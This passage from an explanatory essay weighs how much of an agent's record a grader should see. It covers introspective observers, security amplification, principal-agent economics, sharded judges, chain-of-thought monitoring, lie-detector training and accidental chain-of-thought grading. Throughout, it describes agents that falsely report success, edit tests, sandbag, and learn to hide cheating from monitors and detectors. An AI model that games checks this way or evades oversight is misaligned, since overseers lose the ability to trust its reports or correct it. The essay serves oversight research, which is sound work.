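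The results were least encouraging on the set closest to ordinary coding work, where the task was to judge whether a function that passed its tests was correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. None of the new methods came close to the classifier trained on true answers, and most did worse than simple baselines.

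The model may have had little relevant knowledge in that case. It predicted individual test results with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the diamond programs. A model that often cannot predict whether a function will pass a test is unlikely to have reliable information about whether the function is correct.

### Putting activations into words

More recent methods try to answer open-ended questions from a model's activations. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an activation oracle with several other methods of detecting unwanted behaviour. The oracle's AUROC averaged 0.796 across five tests, slightly below the 0.828 of a more capable outside model that read only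 the transcript.

Access to activations gave the oracle no overall advantage over an outside reader. Oracles can recover only information encoded in the activations they receive, and they sometimes invent plausible answers. The comparison covers only one oracle for one model, so other oracles may do better.

### Training a model to observe itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* mainly proposes having a model answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role. The researchers added an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B that shares the assistant's weights and can use the computation behind the assistant's answers. Someone can ask the observer what the assistant has just done or what it would do next. Because the roles are separate, the researchers could reward the observer only for accuracy about the assistant.

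The researchers trained the observer in two stages. In the first, it learned from example questions and answers. For some of these, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's responses to a prompt, and another model wrote questions and answers about them. The observer saw only the prompt and had to predict what the assistant would do. For others, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the response.

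In the second stage, the observer learned to reason before answering. It estimated, for example, how likely the assistant was to show a certain behaviour after a change to the prompt. The researchers measured the true frequency by running the assistant repeatedly, and rewarded the observer for estimates close to it. An estimate of 70% for a behaviour that occurred in half of the runs had a squared error of 0.04. Throughout both stages, additional training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

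The observer's labels come from what the assistant does and don't depend on whether a person would find the answer believable. This removes one advantage of the human simulator. But the method can label only facts that affect the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant knows that a program has a hidden fault but never acts differently because of it, the observer has no basis for a label.

The five tests covered changes of ethical judgement under pressure from a user, false answers to questions in a dangerous context, cheating on coding tasks, false claims of running code or being human, and numerical estimates that shifted with unrelated information about values. When the methods answered immediately, without written reasoning, the averages were:

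| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied directly to the assistant | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps the observer, since the larger models trained on the same data did much worse. The researchers still cannot tell whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has only learned to predict its behaviour unusually well.

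The observer's largest gains came on changed ethical judgements and shifted estimates, where a transcript may contain little direct evidence. It did about as well as the best alternative on false claims of running code or being human. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user questioned it, and the observer identified the claim as false. An outside reader with the full transcript can often catch such a claim too, because the transcript shows no code being run. This fits the objection that reporting plain events requires no access to the agent's latent knowledge.

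The advantage disappeared when the models reasoned before stating a probability. The observer averaged 0.823, compared with 0.822 for GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that read the transcript. The observer did better than GLM-5.3 on changed ethical judgements and worse on false answers in dangerous contexts. Before the second stage of training, the observer's average with reasoning had been 0.719. The researchers suspect that stating one rounded probability discards information that the immediate format retains, but they haven't tested this.

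Some of the labels also assume that the model has a settled belief. The test of false answers treats the model's answer in an innocuous context as its real belief, and counts a different answer to the same question in a dangerous context as a lie. A model that was unsure all along might also change its answer, which the test could then count as a lie.

The experiment used one model, whose transcripts contained no reasoning, and the test for cheating on code had only 40 examples. The experiment did not include models with deliberately hidden goals or compare the observer with a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought.

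Training the observer evidently improved the assistant too, perhaps by making its account of itself more accurate. On new transcripts generated with the retrained model, questioning the assistant directly gave an average AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776 for the original assistant. The outside monitor's average rose only from 0.828 to 0.848.

The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. A developer who follows this advice can use the observer to audit a finished agent, but not as the grader that rewards the agent during training.

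## The counterargument: a grader that sees more can be influenced in more ways

The worry that an assistant might learn to evade its observer applies to any grader that supplies a reward, and it leads to an argument against showing graders more. Every grader makes mistakes, and the agent wrote much of the text that the grader reads. Training favours whatever scores well, so it will favour any text that happens to make the grader score too high. A longer record gives the agent more places to write, and so more chances to hit on such text.

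A grader's attack surface consists of the parts of its input that the agent can influence and that can change the score. According to this argument, the drawback of access parity is that a grader that reads the whole record has a large attack surface. The agent can exploit it through trial and error, without planning to.

The claim that graders are fallible is easy to support. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, observes that all machine-learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, and treats this as a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. The last step of the argument is more doubtful, because a longer record gives the agent more room to write but also gives the grader more evidence against a false claim.

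### Security amplification and low-bandwidth oversight

Christiano worked on a version of this problem in 2016. He expected any implementation of human judgement to fail on some inputs, because of trickery, threats or even a fault in the software that displays the question. A system that searched hard for human approval would probably find those inputs. He used the term "security amplification" for turning a decision procedure into one whose failures are harder to find.

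Consulting more people does not achieve this. If ten copies of the same person read the same misleading argument, all ten make the same mistake. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* proposes instead to break a question into pieces so simple that none of them could carry such an argument, and to have a separate copy answer each piece. The complexity of a question $Q$ is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

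where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person who picks questions at random, using a mixture of sensible strategies, would come up with $Q$. Rarer questions count as more complex. Christiano felt fairly safe relying on $10^8$ such questions to contain no attack and unsafe relying on $10^{30}$, and he did not know where in between the attacks would begin.

In 2018 Saunders pointed out how unusual this kind of overseer would be. Many readers had pictured a high-bandwidth overseer, a person who spends 15 minutes to a day on an input and reads as much of it as time allows. Christiano's proposal calls for a low-bandwidth overseer, which accepts only inputs from a limited set. The set is finite, so in principle someone could record the person's response to every input in advance and replace the person with the resulting table.

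The limits are very tight. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^8$ two-word phrases and $10^{16}$ four-word phrases, so even a report as short as "all 20 tests pass" comes from a larger set than the one Christiano felt safe about.

An overseer this restricted loses skills that cannot be split into steps. For example, a person who knows French translates partly by intuition. Christiano accepts that the translation will get worse, and that after enough rounds the system may retain no knowledge of French and have to rely on a dictionary. A grader built this way might similarly lose an experienced programmer's sense that a repair looks wrong.

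However, Christiano's proposal does not support hiding the record, because it limits how much each reader sees while the readers together still process the whole input. He wrote that security amplification could not replace informed oversight or protect an overseer from the agent it trains, because the scheme includes a training step that needs informed oversight. He later added that his procedure for breaking up questions could not work on its own. A commenter also objected that a system of safe parts may still behave badly as a whole, and that parts which each see very little may be worse at noticing this.

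### Why extra information never hurts Holmström's employer

A well-known result in economics appears to contradict the attack-surface argument. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries. She sees only an outcome $x$, which depends on both effort and luck, and sets his pay accordingly. Suppose that both of them can also observe a second signal, $y$. Holmström proved that a pay rule that uses $y$ as well as $x$ can make both of them better off exactly when $y$ is informative about effort, however noisy it is. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of $x$ and $y$, given effort $e$, splits into two factors:

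$$f(x, y; e) = g(x, y)\,h(x; e)$$

Effort appears only in the second factor, which does not contain $y$, so anyone who already knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$.

In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but the machine may also fail because of a component he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which component failed, she can pay him more when he couldn't have prevented the failure, so he bears less of the risk of bad luck.

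An extra signal cannot make the employer worse off because she can always ignore it (Duke University lecture notes, 2025). *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes technical cases in which Holmström's result fails and an informative signal has no value. It also proves that these cases are exceptional because they require an exact coincidence in the numbers.

Holmström's result holds even when the worker can influence the signal. Suppose he keeps a work diary and can write whatever he likes in it. He will write that he worked hard. The employer in the model knows how each signal depends on the worker's behaviour, so she expects this and gives the diary no weight, which means it does no harm.

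A grader may lack this protection. A language-model judge responds to text in ways its training fixed, and those responses stay the same while the agent's writing changes. It does not calculate, for each possible log, how likely an honest agent and a dishonest one would be to produce it. Holmström notes that an informative signal may bring no improvement if the employer considers only a limited class of pay rules, such as linear ones. A judge can be more limited still, because it may be unable to reliably follow a rule that ignores the diary. Showing it the diary can then leave the developer worse off.

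### Principals who do better knowing less

Even a principal who reasons perfectly can lose by learning more if she cannot commit to a pay rule in advance. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that easier access to information about a worker's performance can make an employer's threats less credible. Suppose she warns a worker that she will replace him if his results are poor. If she can easily find out why they were poor, she may discover that he is worth keeping. A worker who foresees this has less reason to try hard.

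A program that gives 0 to every failed repair makes no exceptions, but a person who reads the whole record might see that the agent tried six sensible repairs before time ran out, and give some credit to a report that glosses over the failed test. In *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), cutting the flow of information between principal and agent can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what only the agent knows.

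Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes seeing what an expert did from seeing how it turned out. A simple numerical version of his main example can be retold with a consultant who decides whether programs need repair. Half the programs are faulty, and half the consultants are able. An able consultant always recognises a faulty program but can only guess about a sound one. A poor consultant always guesses. Consultants don't know which kind they are, and each wants the client to think he is able.

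Suppose first that the client sees the decision and later learns the truth. If consultants followed their own judgement, her estimate of the chance that this one is able would be:

| Decision | Program was faulty | Program was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Send for repair | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 1/2 |

Sending a program for repair never looks worse than leaving it alone, and it looks much better if the program turns out to be faulty. So even a consultant who believes a program is sound sends it for repair. In the best outcome Prat finds for this case, the consultant is right half the time and the client learns nothing about his ability.

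If the client sees only whether the decision was right, her estimate is 3/5 after a right decision and 1/3 after a wrong one. The consultant does best by being right as often as possible, so he follows his own judgement and is right 5/8 of the time. The client gets better decisions and learns something about the consultant.

A grader that scores an agent's steps by how competent they look could create a similar incentive. The judge in *Orchard* gave some credit for writing tests that reproduce a fault. An agent trained on such scores has a reason to write those tests even when it has evidence that they will not help.

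Prat's conclusion favours showing a principal the consequences of an agent's actions rather than the actions themselves, but Fox and Van Weelden find in *Costly transparency* that seeing consequences can also hurt her when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of being faulty, and leaving a faulty program alone costs 10 while a needless repair costs 1. A consultant who wants to be right leaves the program alone, because he will be right 70% of the time. The client would rather he sent it for repair, since the expected cost is 3 if it is left alone and 0.7 if it is repaired.

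These models give the counterargument only limited support. In Crémer's 1995 paper and in Prat's, the harm arises because the principal cannot commit to a rule in advance. A developer often can, by writing a fixed scoring rule into the training code, but must still decide how much weight the rule gives to text that the agent wrote.

### Who wrote the evidence

A grader that reads only the agent's closing report can be easier to influence than one that sees more, because the agent writes the whole report and the grader has nothing to compare it with. The attack-surface argument is that a shorter input gives the agent less room to influence the grader, but the length of the input matters less than who determined its contents.

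| Part of the view | Who produces it | How far the agent shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The agent | Completely |
| Written reasoning | The agent | Completely, although the text may also affect what the agent does next |
| Actions | The agent | It chooses them, but each one takes a step and may change the task's outcome |
| Tool outputs | The environment, in response to the agent's actions | Indirectly, through its choice of tools and what it applies them to |
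| Independent check of the final state | The developer's program | Only by changing the state, unless the agent can reach the check itself |

In the coding example, the testing software produced the line recording 19 passes and one failure. The agent decided to run the tests but did not choose the result. If the developer shows that line to a report-only grader, the grader gains evidence that can contradict the report. If the developer instead adds 5,000 words of the agent's commentary on its own progress, the grader gains mostly more claims from the agent. Access parity requires both additions, although only the test line gives the grader something to check the agent's claims against.

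*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's written reasoning, while keeping its actions and observations the same, could make language-model judges pass many more failed attempts. This is what we would expect from the distinction by author. It is also a reason to treat written reasoning as claims if a developer hasn't already excluded it from the reward for other reasons.

Agent-written text can also help a grader. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had a language model distinguish sound code changes from defective ones. Its AUROC was 0.71 without any description of the change, 0.88 with an honest description, and 0.56, close to chance, when an adversary controlled the description. The adversary wrote to win approval, and training an agent on the grader's verdicts would push it to do the same.

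Evidence can also move between the categories in the table. When o3-mini learned to edit its tests, test results that looked independent became partly the agent's own work. A developer who relies on tool outputs or state checks has to prevent the agent from tampering with them.

### A grader that gets worse during training

In the coding example, honesty earns the agent more reward than lying only while the grader's false-acceptance rate $q$ is below 0.2. For the report-only grader, $q$ is already 1 and cannot rise. Suppose a grader that sees the whole record accepts one false claim in ten. Honesty then earns more at first, but if the counterargument is right, $q$ will rise as the agent learns what this grader accepts.

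A grader that accepts only one in ten false reports on average can still accept one kind nearly every time. Suppose that before training the agent admits 90% of its failures and makes a false claim about the other 10%. One in a hundred of these false claims takes a form that the whole-record grader accepts 90% of the time. The grader accepts 9% of the rest, so its overall acceptance rate is about 10%. The average false claim earns less than an admission, but the rare form earns 0.9 on average.

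The effect on training depends on how heavily the developer charges the agent for departing from its earlier habits. Under the method described earlier, in which $\beta$ sets the size of that charge, the optimal behaviour would be:

| Stage | Grader | Failures with a false claim | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Report only | 10% | 100% |
| | Whole record | 10% | 10% |
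| Heavy charge ($\beta = 0.5$) | Report only | 35% | 100% |
| | Whole record | 8% | 13% |
| Light charge ($\beta = 0.1$) | Report only | 99.7% | 100% |
| | Whole record | 56% | 88% |

With the heavy charge, the whole-record grader slightly reduces false claims, although those that remain are a little harder to catch. With the light charge, a form of false claim that the agent at first used in only one in a thousand failures comes to make up most of its false claims. The grader itself doesn't change, but its false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 88% because the agent now makes a different kind of claim. A developer who measured the rate before training would have concluded that honesty earned more reward than false claims.

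These numbers depend on the assumption that the grader has a weak spot, and some graders may have none that the agent ever finds. But a starting rate of one in ten is generous, given how poorly Advani's judges recognised false success before any agent had trained against them. The experiments by Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem comes from keeping the grader fixed, since only the monitor that kept learning alongside the agent eliminated the use of forbidden answers.

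Even after it has worsened, the whole-record grader in the table rewards fewer false claims than the report-only grader, so the counterargument gives no reason to prefer the latter. It is a stronger argument against replacing an independent check with a judge that reads everything. Suppose a fresh run of the tests wrongly passes a broken program 5% of the time, because the fault does not always show. If the developer shows the test result and the whole record to one judge and trusts its overall verdict, the agent's text may persuade the judge to excuse a failed test. The judge could then accept broken programs well over 5% of the time.

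The developer can prevent this by letting the record lower the score but never raise it. A success report earns 1 only if the fresh tests pass and the judge finds no contradiction in the record. The false-acceptance rate then cannot exceed 5%, whatever the agent writes. This rule restores the protection that Holmström's employer has, because a persuasive record can at most leave the test result unchanged.

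The rule also has a drawback. If the judge wrongly objects to one in ten true success reports, an honest agent's average reward falls from 0.68 to 0.62. That is still more than an agent that always claims success would earn, which is at most 0.56. The rule does not guarantee that honest agents will earn more when the tests do not cover a claim, such as the claim that the agent reread its changes, because the record is then the only evidence.

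### Dividing the questions among several judges

A developer who needs a judge to read the whole record can give it fewer questions at a time. In a method they call sharding, Akinwande and colleagues divide a long list of requirements into small groups, give each group to a separate run of the judge, and combine the verdicts. Every run still sees all the evidence, whereas low-bandwidth oversight limits what each reader sees.

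In a first test without an adversary, Akinwande and colleagues divided the grading criteria among separate runs of the judge. The judge graded attempts to replicate research papers, which experts had also graded against the same detailed criteria. They measured agreement between the judge and the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With 116 criteria, a single run of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.604, and 0.598 when it had the combined computing budget of all the separate runs. Dividing the criteria raised agreement to 0.789.

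They explain the result with a simple model. If a judge returns $n$ verdicts in one run with a computing budget $b$, the probability that it flags an unmet criterion is

$$\rho \, g(b/n) \, h(n)$$

Here $\rho$ is the chance that the evidence could expose the failure, $g$ rises with the budget per verdict, and $h$ falls once the number of verdicts exceeds what the judge can handle. A larger budget improves only $g$, whereas sharding raises $h$. When fitted to a set of artificial grading tasks, the model accounted for 91% of the variation.

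Access parity can raise $\rho$ in the formula, since a grader that never receives the failed test's output may have no evidence of the failure. Akinwande and colleagues varied the number of verdicts but kept the evidence the same, so their results don't show whether a judge would have been safer with less to read. Comparing judges given different amounts of evidence would directly test the counterargument's last premise.

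They then added an adversary, also Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to get unmet criteria approved without changing the work. On one submission, the share of unmet criteria that the single judge accepted rose from 8.0% to 30.3% under attack, while the sharded judge accepted 4.2%. As the adversary searched more widely, the single judge accepted more unmet criteria on this submission, and the sharded judge's rate stayed about the same. In the coding example, lying would increase the agent's expected reward at a false-acceptance rate of 30% but not at 4%, although a criterion in a grading list is only roughly comparable to a false report.

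The average effect was much smaller. Sharding reduced wrongful acceptance by an average of 9.0 percentage points across four submissions, which implies an average of only about 3 points on the other three. On one of those three, the attacked single judge accepted 40.8% of the unmet criteria, so sharding must have left the rate above 30%. Yet the paper describes sharding as removing the adversary's advantage wherever it reduces ordinary errors.

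Sharding brought little or no benefit when the judge could check each item separately. Dividing a set of unrelated code changes among several runs made no clear difference to how many defective ones passed. A single run had not been overloaded. The coding agent's claim about 20 tests is probably similar, because one line of output settles it. A report on a large project, with dozens of claims that all require an understanding of the whole program, is more like the submissions on which sharding helped.

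Sharding also gave limited protection when the adversary could make a persuasive case on each criterion separately. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on legal documents that lawyers had graded. The attack raised the single judge's wrongful acceptance rate from 33% to 51%, and sharding lowered it only to 40%. Adding a second model that argued against each claim of success reduced the rate to 16%, below the sharded judge's 26% without any attack.

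Adding an opposing model is a form of debate, and here the judge already had all the evidence. Earlier experiments with debate in that situation had mixed results. Akinwande and colleagues also found little benefit from such additions when there was no adversary, and none on the legal documents. Opposition seems to have helped mainly because someone was trying to mislead the judge, and training may create that condition.

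An adversary that adapted over five rounds did better. By the end, the judge with an opposing model had accepted 39% of the unmet criteria at least once, compared with 55% for sharding alone and 52% for the single judge. The opposing model also led the judge to reject between 24% and 31% of the criteria that the work met. In the coding example, a grader that rejected a quarter of true success reports would lower an honest agent's average reward from 0.68 to 0.53 and weaken the incentive to repair the program.

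## Keeping the agent's private reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called it a mistake when a grader received an agent's chain of thought during training. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Leaving it out withholds what is often the most revealing part of the record from the grader. For example, a coding agent might write in its chain of thought that one test still fails and that it will claim success anyway.

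### Watching an agent and rewarding it

A developer can use an agent's chain of thought to monitor the agent or to reward it. A monitor flags suspicious reasoning for a person to review without changing the score. When a grader reads the same reasoning, that reasoning affects the score, so training shapes it. Full access parity would merge these uses, because the grader would receive everything, including the chain of thought.

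An agent can avoid a penalty for what it wrote by writing something else. In the coding example, suppose that a grader with the test log detects every false claim, while a grader without it detects only those that the agent's reasoning gives away. A failed attempt would then earn:

| What the agent does after failing | Report only | Report and reasoning | Report and test log | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
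| Claims success, and its reasoning shows that it knows better | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims success, and its reasoning doesn't mention the failure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Admits the failure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the grader has no log but reads the agent's private reasoning, it can penalise a false claim only when the agent admits there that the claim is false. Training would then favour agents that make the claim without admitting this in their reasoning, and a monitor would no longer find any sign of it. A grader that has the log and reads it correctly gains nothing from the reasoning. Real graders misread long logs, so the reasoning might help them at first, but only while the agent keeps writing candidly. The case for withholding the reasoning is strongest when it holds the only evidence of misconduct, which is also when a grader would gain the most from reading it.

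The chain of thought adds to the grader's attack surface, as does anything else the agent writes. Training on it can also reduce monitorability, OpenAI's term for how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is being deceptive.

### A monitor inside the reward

In March 2025 OpenAI published a study of both uses, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first used GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a simple prompt to monitor a frontier reasoning model as it trained on coding tasks. The reasoning model had to add features to programs until all the tests passed, and it found two general ways to stop the tests from running properly.

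The monitor caught 60% of the attempts that used either exploit when it saw only the agent's actions and final outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought. Its precision was similar, at 81% and 77% respectively. The researchers identified the exploits in hindsight with a simple text search, so the actions apparently contained enough evidence too, but the reasoning made that evidence easier for a language model to recognise.

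In the second part of the study, Baker and colleagues included a monitor's verdict in the reward. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought. They trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks and told it in the prompt not to edit the tests, but left it able to do so. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

In the ordinary run, the agent earned its reward by passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, and wrote about it so openly that the monitor eventually caught nearly all of it. In the other run, the agent earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. This agent solved more tasks properly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero. In one example, the agent discussed plausible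 repairs to the program in its reasoning, then changed a test to make it pass.

A developer without the separate check on the tests would have seen the alarms disappear and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

The same monitor was more useful as a filter than as part of the reward. The researchers let each agent try a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained with the monitor in its reward did better on this test than the agent trained without it, and cheated no more. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly, while the other agent's share stayed low. The drawback of filtering was that, by the middle of training, the agent trained without the monitor often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 tries.

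These results don't show what would happen under full access parity. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheating could escape notice only because the monitor never saw the agent's actions. A grader with the whole record would have seen the edited tests. The experiment corresponds to the table's column for report and reasoning, and it confirms that penalising the reasoning can remove evidence of misconduct faster than it removes the misconduct. More elaborate cheating might require written reasoning, which would make it harder to hide.

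OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought. A company that wants to show users presentable reasoning can have a separate model summarise it instead. But training on the chain of thought can also make agents more capable, and that benefit is harder to get another way. Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the disadvantage of not training on it, which might mean releasing a slightly less capable model or running a more expensive one.

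Monitoring the agent's reasoning can influence training slightly even when the reward ignores it. OpenAI's staff used the monitor's alarms to find and repair faults in the training tasks. Exploits that the agent never mentioned in its reasoning would have been less likely to raise an alarm, so the agent could keep being rewarded for them. Baker's team had found no evidence of this effect but thought it needed study.

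### Lie detectors in preference learning

A developer might hope to avoid the problem with a detector that reads a model's activations, which the model cannot edit as easily as its text. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied when training with such a detector produces honest models.

The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts given to an assistant, a user's question, one truthful reply, and one reply that the background contradicts. In one example, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asked whether anything unusual had happened. A reply counts as deceptive only if the earlier text directly contradicts it, which is close to the definition of a misreport.

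Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples, using the true answers, and then used it to help label the rest. They assumed that the people doing the labelling would prefer a lie if they did not notice it. A truthful reply was therefore worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share $t$ of the lies, the average lie is worth

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

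which is less than the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of the lies. On that average, honesty should have been the better policy in all three of these training runs:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second run, the average lie was worth only about 0.29, yet the model ended up lying almost every time because it had learned to tell lies that the detector tended to miss. This is the same shift as in the previous section's calculation, where a false-acceptance rate measured before training was a poor guide to the rate afterwards. The values given for lies are approximate here because the model trained against a second network that had learned to predict the labels.

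Detector accuracy was one of three conditions that mattered. With GRPO, the deception rate jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies.

The amount of exploration also mattered. Under GRPO, the model learns from replies it generates during training, so it can discover lies that the detector misses. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses a fixed set of paired replies instead, and models trained with it lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

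The third condition was the size of $\beta$, the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of replies were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, but a high enough penalty brought lying close to zero. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave think that in that case the network predicting the labels had seen too few successful lies to learn that they were rewarded. When they used a more powerful network, the trained models generally lied more, because the new network had learned the labels more exactly, including the detector's mistakes.

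The detector was still somewhat useful even after a model had learned to evade it. Many of the lies from the second run scored below the threshold for an alarm but well above truthful replies. A developer could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also have caused more false alarms.

These findings suggest that the case against training on a detector holds only under some conditions. Such training can produce honest models, but the developer needs to know how often the detector will catch the lies that the model learns to tell, and a test on existing lies may not reveal that. The main experiments also used short conversations and a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the largest training runs could use such a heavy penalty. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a follow-up on coding agents, found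 that evasion also emerged when models learned on their own to write the expected test answers into their programs.

### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

A developer may decide to withhold the chain of thought from the grader but expose it by accident. Anthropic reported that its reward function saw the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

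The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would almost certainly have missed it. A more thorough check is to change only the reasoning in a finished attempt and see whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

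The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system to detect graders that saw the chain of thought. It ran the system on past training and found such graders in parts of the training for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the damage was probably slight. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence for that conclusion.

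OpenAI found no easily measured difference between the scores graders gave with and without the reasoning. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got a similar result. The reviewer mostly agreed and thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

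The remaining concern comes from the size of the training run. Two graders that never see the reasoning may disagree in perhaps 3% of cases merely because their prompts differ slightly. If the reasoning changed the verdict in another 1% of cases, OpenAI's comparison might not have revealed it. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the text of the attempts with changed verdicts would come to

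$$10^{13} \times 1.5\% \times 1\% = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

tokens. Training on 1.5 billion tokens could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. An effect too small to measure in the grader could therefore add up to a large one in the agent.

In the review's hypothetical case, the model mentions wanting power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, but the average score would barely move, and the monitorability measure would not change if the rest of the reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this general kind. Even then, a monitor would probably notice if the model tried to do damage. The developer would mainly have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the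 model's aims.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. The review finds this convincing for those properties, but rare statements about a model's goals may change at a different speed.

The argument from scale assumes that a weak influence on the reward changes the agent in proportion to its strength, and it relies on a guess about the size of OpenAI's training. It is a reason not to treat the reassuring measurements as conclusive, but it isn't evidence that harm occurred.

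### Training on outputs can change the reasoning

Training still shapes the chain of thought when the grader cannot see it. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so reasoning that comes before a high score becomes more common. Models learn to reason well this way, so a developer could not remove this effect without losing that learning.

Training on outputs may also alter the reasoning more directly, because the same network writes both. If a grader gives low scores to reports that express doubt, the agent might learn to express less doubt everywhere, including in reasoning that the grader never reads. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025, because developers have to train a model's answers to follow usage policies. According to Redwood Research, researchers have since observed this spillover, and it may well matter more for OpenAI's models than the accidental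 grading did.

Ryan Greenblatt has a similar view of Anthropic's models. In Redwood Research's article, he guesses that they write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that training on outputs is a larger cause of this than the accidents. A model that doesn't distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and its answer, and sometimes thinks in the answer, would carry habits from one to the other. He doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

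Penalising a model during training for departing from its earlier behaviour may also affect whether its reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit coding tasks despite instructions not to. The model trained with the penalty gave reasoning that did not match what it did, while the model trained without it reasoned openly about the exploits. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, by contrast, a stronger penalty had favoured honesty. The penalty may have kept the coding model's reasoning close to its original, innocent style while the reward changed its actions. With only one run of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

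A developer can also pass on altered reasoning by training a new model on text from an older one. Even a developer that withholds reasoning from every grader could therefore end up with a model whose reasoning reveals little, and would need to measure monitorability to find out.

### Losing evidence of intent

A grader that can't see the agent's chain of thought can still check most claims about events, such as whether a test failed. It has much more trouble judging why something happened. If the agent stops with one test failing, it may have run out of ideas or held back on purpose, and its actions could be the same in both cases.

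OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives deliberate underperformance in safety research as an example of misconduct that actions alone may not reveal. Very destructive actions are usually enough to show misconduct on their own. A grader that sees only actions can therefore penalise an agent for disabling a security system, but it cannot treat a deliberate failure differently from an honest one.

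Losing information about the agent's motives matters less for the reward than for the developer's understanding of the agent. To reward honest reports, the grader needs to know whether the report is true, and the agent's motives don't determine that. Motives matter more when people decide whether to release the agent or stop its training, and a monitor can supply the evidence for those decisions without affecting the score.

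That division of work depends on a monitor that can learn something from the reasoning.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

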